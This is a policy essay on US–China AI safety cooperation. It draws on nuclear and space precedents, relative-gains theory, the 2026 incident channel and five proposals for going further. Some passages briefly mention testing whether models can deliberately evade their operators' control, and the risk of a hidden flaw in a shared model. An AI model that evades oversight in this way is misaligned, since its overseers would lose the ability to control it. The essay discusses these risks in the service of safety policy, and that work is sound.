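The United States has helped a rival make dangerous technology safer before. According to Bucknall and colleagues, in the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links (PALs), locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch would have threatened Americans too. Early PALs were also simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons.

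The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined this kind of help in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), which compares American attempts to share nuclear safety and security techniques with the Soviet Union, later Russia, and with China. Some of the attempts failed. According to Hatz's summary of the study, the outcome depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. When a technique is simple, one side can describe the idea and leave the other to build its own version. A more complex technique requires specialists from both countries to work together closely, which they will do only if trust is high, because each side risks exposing sensitive information about its own weapons.

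Ding's finding fits the space record fairly well. The two sides could specify the contact surfaces of a docking ring on paper, but discussing the thruster controls led to awkward meetings and a special trip to Houston. Apollo–Soyuz also suggests that engineers can build some of the trust while working together. The NASA team that flew to Moscow in 1970 expected the Soviets to refuse, but within five years the two sides were sharing accounts of failed flights. RAND draws a related lesson from the PAL case, that contact between experts can make cooperation possible years later.

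Much of that contact has weakened with China. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, worked on nuclear cooperation between China and the United States. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), he recalls that China came late to nuclear science, power and security and was eager to learn, while the United States was pre-eminent and eager to resume a collaboration that the 1949 revolution had interrupted. This arrangement suited both countries because the gap between them was wide, but the gap in AI is narrow and neither country would accept being the one that learns from the other.

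The US and Chinese governments opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing about ten years ago. Strategic competition has since derailed official work, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit (NTI, 2026), but experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026. Their meeting kept a channel of communication open, although private experts cannot make commitments for a government.

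For AI, Ding's finding implies that rivals should find it much easier to share a definition of an incident than an equivalent of the PAL, which would presumably be a lock that stopped anyone from running a dangerous system without permission. Engineers would need to know a great deal about each other's chips and models to design such a lock together, so the tools that offer the most protection may also require the most trust.

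The nuclear comparison also has limits. Hatz notes that critics cite AI's many civilian uses, the difficulty of detecting it and the number of private developers. American and Soviet officials both knew what an unauthorised nuclear explosion would look like, but experts disagree about what form an AI catastrophe would take and how likely one is.

### Who sees what crosses, and who gains from it

Customs officers could list the radios that NASA sent to Moscow, but it would have been harder to track what Soviet engineers learned in informal conversation. Most of what AI researchers exchange is also knowledge, and a useful idea can be passed on in a conversation or a few lines of code. The best protection is to keep the models in their own countries, where each government could run an agreed test on its own computers. Early trials suggest that secure environments can also keep the test questions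 private from the people whose model is being tested. Joint research in a shared laboratory would be far harder to monitor.

Prestige matters in AI as it did in space. Hatz cites work by Barnhart that uses the space race to explain how prestige might drive US–Chinese rivalry in AI. A leader who wants to claim that their country came first has little reason to share credit with a rival. Low-profile work on test methods gives neither side much prestige, so it is easier to accept but less attractive to politicians. AI is also dual-use, and its military value gives officials another reason for caution.

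An AI agreement could distribute gains and burdens very unevenly, even if prestige were not at stake. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a hypothetical scenario in which the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips and a far more capable system than China. Beijing threatens war, and the two sides agree that China may check that American development is moving slowly. Inspectors do most of their work in the United States because China has few chips to monitor. The United States might also give China access to the previous generation of models, or direct economic benefits. Given these burdens, the United States would find the deal attractive only if it seriously feared the alternative.

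An agreement that favours the leader can fail too. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that a rival will not regard a plan as fair if it locks in another country's lead. They add that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

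The United States and China also complement each other less in AI than the partners did on the ISS. Their companies build broadly similar models, and neither country needs the other's help to keep its systems running. Each could contribute its own languages and cultural knowledge to a joint test, which would be useful but would not hold a partnership together after a crisis. Both are exposed to AI accidents, which ties them together in a sense. But a country that left the station would have lost engines or electricity at once, while one that abandoned an AI safety project might notice no harm for years.

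Support from leaders is uncertain for the same reasons. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the habit of treating AI as a race that only one side can win has turned ambitious proposals into minimal pledges. Small technical projects may survive this, as small space projects did in the 1980s, if officials do not ban them.

### What AI changes in Grieco's formula

In Grieco's formula, U = V − k(W − V), a deal's value to a state, U, falls as the partner's gain, W, grows relative to the state's own gain, V. The coefficient k measures how much the state cares about that gap. AI affects V, W and k.

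There are good reasons to expect a high k for frontier AI. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco expected k to rise when a state was in relative decline and when its partner could easily turn gains into military power. Gains in a general-purpose technology are about as easy to convert as any. Lieshout would expect near-equality to make both sides even more sensitive to relative gains. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race in which everyone places enormous value on arriving first would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research. Snidal found that relative gains matter less when more than two states compete, but two countries dominate frontier AI.

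Even so, W probably changes most. Washington and Moscow had a high k in 1975, but they cooperated by designing a mission that kept W low. With AI, one mistake can make W very large. Suppose, again for illustration, that a joint project is worth 4 to one state and 4.5 to its rival, with a 5 percent chance of a leak. If the leak would give the rival another 10, as a leaked component might, the rival's expected gain is 4.5 + 0.05 × 10 = 5. The gap is 1, and the project is worthwhile for the first state if k is below 4. If the leak is a full set of frontier weights worth 100, the rival's expected gain is 9.5, the gap grows to 5.5, and k must be below about 0.7. To bring the limit back to 4, the state would have to cut the chance of a leak from 5 percent to 0.5 percent.

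If a project keeps the partner away from the weights, the large loss disappears from W, and a state with a fairly high k can still accept. Safety also changes V, because each country benefits when the other has fewer accidents. Suppose 3 of the rival's gain of 4.5 comes from having fewer accidents, which it cannot use against anyone. The first state then has only 1.5 to worry about, which is less than its own gain of 4, so the deal is worth accepting however high k is. Sharing PALs made sense for the same reason.

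Safety and strength may not be so separate. Hatz cites a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase the overall danger, because it encourages competitors to release less mature systems sooner. If a Chinese laboratory used American safety advice to release a powerful model six months earlier, that advice would have produced a strategic gain.

### How much of AI passes

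One argument that frontier AI fails the test is that making a model safe requires studying the model itself, and the researchers who know most about it also know how to make it more capable. That knowledge can't be separated out the way a docking system could be separated from the rest of a spacecraft. A leak would be immediate and might be permanent, companies would resist, and each government would suspect the other of using safety talks to catch up. Politicians could also present years of meetings as progress while the dangerous work went on elsewhere.

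This seems right about joint training, access to each other's unreleased models, and tests that require sharing the best ways to bring out dangerous abilities. Such work resembles the proposal in Webb's 1964 study to put an American spacecraft on a Soviet rocket, because neither side could withhold much.

That argument is less persuasive for incident reports, common safety procedures and some verification tools. The rival already has most of the knowledge involved, and each side can decide in advance what to disclose. These activities also require fewer meetings between the people who build the most advanced models. RAND and Bucknall et al. reached similar views about procedures from different starting points, which is some reason for confidence.

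It is harder to tell whether such limited work would be useful. COSPAS–SARSAT is somewhat encouraging, because it helped save hundreds of people while relations were poor, and its partners exchanged no technology. A channel for reporting AI incidents could be just as narrow. But a ship's emergency beacon sends its own signal, so help can set out without anyone having to admit a mistake. An AI incident may stay hidden until a company tells its government, which then has to decide whether to tell its rival.

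## Current proposals for US–China cooperation on AI

By November 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold talks on AI risks and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Their first such talks, in Geneva in May 2024, had gone badly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) blames mismatched delegations. Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing's team included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion moved to politics and trade. The Apollo–Soyuz working groups had avoided this problem by having docking engineers from both countries work directly with each other.

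In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi each declared that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had to reveal anything or give anything up, because each already wanted this for its own reasons. MacCarthy and Schonander say that officials negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, and think it could be a model for later understandings. Similar declarations would be easy to make, but they would give neither country a way to check what the other does.

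### From Beijing to Shenzhen

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the renewed talks to April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and shared it with selected organisations so they could strengthen their systems. The group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

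In May, President Trump met Xi in Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from "nonstate actors". China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between governments.

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, held the first session in New York in September. *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept export controls on chips out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry called it the countries' first dialogue on AI and said it took place within their trade consultations. *China,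 US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) includes no details of the discussion from the ministry's spokesman.

Xi visited Washington later that week, and the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical, except that the White House promised another exchange "by" November and the Chinese government "in" November. The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) said the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

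On 10 November, Bessent gave a fuller agenda, saying he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them subject to human judgement (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In an interview the next day, covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Later in the interview he described a narrower promise, that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. That version would leave each country free to let software direct smaller attacks. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*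 (2026) quotes neither version. In this Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, which is compatible with Bessent's description but much vaguer.

Neither Xinhua nor Bessent reported an AI dialogue session in Shenzhen, so it is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

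The incident channel requires very little of either side. It resembles the US military's existing practice of warning China when objects in orbit may collide. The country that would otherwise hear nothing about the other's accidents benefits more. The channel's usefulness depends largely on what counts as an incident, which neither government defined when it announced the channel.

### Five ways to go further

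Analysts have proposed more than the two governments have agreed to. Sheehan (2026) offers the most cautious plan in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, propose that experts exchange technical practices. They also discuss bolder ideas from Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, and Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes the most ambitious plan, a jointly owned laboratory. None of these writers draws on the history of space cooperation, but most of their plans have a rough precedent in it.

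| Proposal | What would cross between the sides | Who could gain more | Nearest space precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheehan: separate safety work | News of threats, approaches to testing, experience of regulation | China on testing, the United States on regulation | Joint working group on space medicine |
| MacCarthy and Schonander: technical exchange | Test procedures and safeguards | Probably China at first | Apollo–Soyuz working groups, without a flight |
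| Triolo: crisis mechanism | What each side would treat as unacceptable | The side with more to lose from theft or attack | Apollo–Soyuz emergency rules |
| McGuire: limits on both sides | Evidence that each is keeping to its limits | Depends on how tightly the limits bind each side | NASA's tracking of Soyuz 16 |
| Goldstein and Salib: joint laboratory | Researchers, methods, finished models and computing power | Whoever starts behind | Kennedy's offer of a joint Moon landing |

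### Working separately and comparing notes

Sheehan calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer for its own security, whatever the other did. The two would then share information about emerging threats and good ways to detect and reduce dangerous capabilities. Officials would handle the sensitive subjects, and private experts could discuss the rest.

Sheehan thinks the most valuable exchange would cover how to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade its operator's control. China would probably learn more at first, because research on frontier AI safety is newer there. But Chinese researchers have been inventive with much less computing power, and Sheehan thinks they may well make the next advances. The United States could learn from China's experience of regulation. Over four years China has built the world's most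 detailed AI rules, including mandatory registration and testing of models, and Sheehan says this did not dramatically slow innovation. He does not want Americans to copy the whole system, parts of which conflict with free speech.

Sheehan knows that describing how to test for a dangerous ability can help someone build it. He suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique made models 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to adopt it. This rule is sensible but would be hard to apply, because nobody can reliably measure either percentage before sharing the technique. When the details seem too risky, he suggests discussing testing in more general terms, which would also make the talks less useful.

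The other purpose of the talks is to find out how seriously the rival takes safety. Without information, Sheehan argues, leaders will assume that the other side is ignoring safety to win. American officials could not simply believe a Chinese claim to be testing for some risk, but specialists can often tell from a conversation whether someone has thought hard about a problem. The CIA learned about Soviet spacesuits this way in 1972. Sheehan concedes that understanding a risk does not guarantee action on it. A delegation could also describe excellent tests that its own country's companies never run.

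### Regular meetings between specialists

MacCarthy and Schonander endorse Sheehan's idea of parallel work and give it a more definite form. Technical experts from government agencies would meet often, supported by officials senior enough to speak for their governments. They would start with a short list of risks:

- models that help hackers attack computer systems
- models that make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build or use
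- unreliable models whose errors could do catastrophic harm to critical infrastructure

For each risk, the experts would compare how they test models before release, including by red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They would also compare safeguards, such as ways to keep a model inside a secure environment. MacCarthy and Schonander agree with the AI researchers Christina Knight and Scott Singer, who suggest that the talks aim for "a shared understanding of risk" and best practices for reducing it.

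This would reveal more than Sheehan's general discussions. Hacking is a difficult subject to begin with because tests for it can draw on secret expertise, as Bucknall and colleagues found. The experts could compare how they organise such tests without showing each other successful attacks, but they would then learn less about whether the tests work.

MacCarthy and Schonander also want the United States and China to discuss the security of open-source models, which users can download and alter outside the developer's control. Nobody yet knows how to make safeguards survive such changes. Almost all Chinese models are open source, so Chinese developers would benefit from a solution. Americans would benefit too, since anyone can download these models and use them against American targets. MacCarthy and Schonander say Washington should not press China to give up open models, because Beijing would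 take this as an attempt to hold back its industry.

The meetings would resemble those of the Apollo–Soyuz working groups, but AI experts would have no joint mission or launch date, and so less reason to persist with awkward questions. NASA kept asking about Soviet thrusters and failed flights because its own astronauts were going to fly.

### Crisis rules and mutual limits

Triolo proposes that the two governments set up a crisis mechanism and define "red lines" for AI-enabled hacking, biological threats, military escalation by autonomous systems, the theft of models and misuse by third parties. The Apollo–Soyuz teams similarly agreed in advance that in an emergency the craft would undock and each control centre would look after its own. To agree on a red line, a government has to reveal what it fears and perhaps what it would tolerate. A rule against stealing models would help the United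 States more than China as long as American models are ahead.

MacCarthy and Schonander thought in July that Triolo's proposal was more than the next phase of talks could achieve. Within three months, the two governments had announced an incident channel, which is part of what a crisis mechanism would need. They have not announced any red lines, so the harder part of the proposal is still untested.

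McGuire would go further and seek agreements that place "some constraints on China's development of AI" along with "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". Each government would then want evidence that the other was complying. NASA had a simple version of such evidence in 1974, when it tracked Soyuz 16 from its own ground stations, but a model in training is much harder to monitor than a spacecraft.

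MacCarthy and Schonander object that McGuire treats the talks as arms control. They want the two sides to exchange information regularly without trading concessions. Limits might follow once the two sides had rebuilt some trust. Their talks could continue for years without affecting any dangerous system, while under McGuire's approach the two sides could argue over the limits and never get to the technical exchange.

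### The case for a joint laboratory

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, propose that the United States and China jointly own the world's best AI laboratory. They think the danger comes from one side having a powerful technology that the other lacks, so they want to ensure both get it at the same time. Most people who worry about technology transfer want instead to limit what the rival learns.

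One argument for US–China cooperation on frontier AI is that a race would be dangerous. The winner might gain military dominance that nobody could challenge, and the loser might face annihilation in a war. The race could also cause a war before anyone won it, because a country that saw itself falling behind would have a strong incentive to attack before its rival gained permanent supremacy. If both countries obtained the technology together, the balance of power would survive and neither would have this reason to attack.

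Goldstein and Salib call AI disarmament a "nonstarter" because the same AI models that have military uses could also speed up science, cure diseases and create great wealth, and a country that gave them up would lose those benefits. The United States and Russia did agree to limit nuclear missiles in the New START treaty, but a country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools or hospitals.

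The alternative is for the two governments to promise to share their best models. It relies on models being "non-rivalrous", meaning that one country can use a model without leaving less for the other. This property also makes theft so dangerous. If the leading country handed over a copy, the other would catch up at once, and the leader would lose almost nothing except its lead. But either government could break the promise by developing a better model in secret and sharing an inferior one.

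The joint laboratory is meant to solve this problem of credibility. As long as it built the world's best models, each country would know that it had the best available, because it would own them. Goldstein and Salib describe how it would work:

1. A leading American company and a leading Chinese one, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, would merge their staff, knowledge and intellectual property. Goldstein and Salib suggest the name "OpenSeek".
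2. Both governments would direct their AI investments to the laboratory, so that it could hire the best researchers and gather the world's largest stock of computing power.
3. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values.
4. The two countries would divide the computing power for running the models roughly equally.

The last step is necessary because a country with 1/10,000 as much computing power could run only 1/10,000 as many copies of the model, so owning the same model would not make it an equal.

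Goldstein and Salib argue that the leaks that worry security officials would be an advantage in a joint laboratory, because the rival states would need to advance together. They give the example of Silicon Valley parties, where engineers from competing companies pick up one another's ideas. They also expect a joint laboratory to be safer because it could take more care. Competing countries are tempted to spend less on keeping AI under control, for fear that caution will make them lose the race.

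### What joint ownership would leave unsolved

Equal ownership can produce unequal gains if one country starts ahead. Lieshout argued that states should compare a deal with what they would have without it. Suppose, for illustration, that the shared model is worth 10 to each country, and that without the laboratory the United States expects 8 and China 5. The United States would gain 2 and China 5. Under Grieco's formula, the United States should accept only if k, its sensitivity to the gap in gains, is below about 0.67.

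If the race also exposes each country to a risk of war or loss of control worth 6, and the laboratory would remove that risk, the gains become 8 and 11. The gap is still 3, but the deal is worthwhile for the United States at any k below about 2.7. The case for the laboratory therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the race is and whether a joint laboratory would end it, so an American official who expects to win safely has little reason to join.

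Even with a joint laboratory, each government would need to know that its rival had no better model hidden elsewhere. A secret programme would be harder to run if the best researchers all worked at the joint laboratory, but those researchers could also take what they had learned home and start one. If an American company outside the merger overtook the laboratory, China would lose the assurance it had joined for, so the US government might have to absorb or restrain its own most successful firms.

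Kennedy's offer of a joint Moon landing is the precedent closest in ambition to the joint laboratory. Webb worried that either side could ruin such a project by withdrawing. That is less of a concern here because each country would keep a complete copy of every model. But the laboratory would lack the mutual dependence that kept the ISS partners together, since a country that left would lose access only to future models. That loss might matter a great deal in a fast-moving field, but less if a model could do most of the next round of research by itself.

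Using one base model also carries a risk that Goldstein and Salib do not discuss. A hidden flaw in the model would affect both countries at once, possibly including their armed forces.

Dividing computing power looks hardest to achieve, because American policy is to keep the best chips from China. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, including on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said Nvidia's H200, its second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced that China could buy under licence, and that China's own chips were probably many years behind. Congress would also have to accept spending public money on a merger with a Chinese company while the White House is trying to restrict ordinary research with Chinese scientists.

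### Who objects, and what the replies are worth

Trump has resisted calls to slow down AI development because, he says, slowing down would help China catch up. Even after agreeing to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. This concern is an objection to McGuire's limits and a much stronger one to a joint laboratory. It is a weak objection to Sheehan's plan and the Brookings plan, since neither would require the US or China to slow down.

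Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). In Grieco's terms, this fear of relative loss is a very high k. Bessent also leads the American side of the talks. He has said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. He has also said that the promise to keep humans in military decisions has nothing to do with competition. His support for the talks is consistent with his warning as long as the talks do not affect the American lead.

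McGuire wants tighter export controls so that the United States keeps the largest possible lead, but he says that even an escalation of those controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". The United States has cooperated with a rival in space during other disputes. It let its main space agreement with the Soviet Union lapse in 1982 but continued to run a rescue system with the Soviets, and after 2014 it bought Soyuz seats from Russia while sanctioning it.

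Sheehan himself objects to talks in which China offers more safety work in return for better chips. He doubts that a government would do the work properly if it saw safety as a concession to someone else, and he would have the United States walk away if Chinese officials wanted only such a trade. The governments made this kind of bargaining easier than it needed to be by having two economic officials, Bessent and He, hold the first AI session during tariff negotiations. The heads of the delegations were better matched than in Geneva, but MacCarthy and Schonander had asked for technical experts as well as politically influential officials.

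Another worry is that China would learn more from the talks than it gave away. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials reply that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for Americans to attend, but Chinese officials can also use the talks to learn about the United States. The argument is strongest where the United States knows less about Chinese AI than China knows about American AI, as was the case with the Soviet and American space programmes.

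The Chinese government also worries about technology transfer. Two Chinese ministries have proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). They said they wanted to stop AI technology from escaping control or spreading improperly while allowing normal international exchanges. If they adopt the controls, Chinese researchers may need permission to share some of the methods that American experts most want to discuss.
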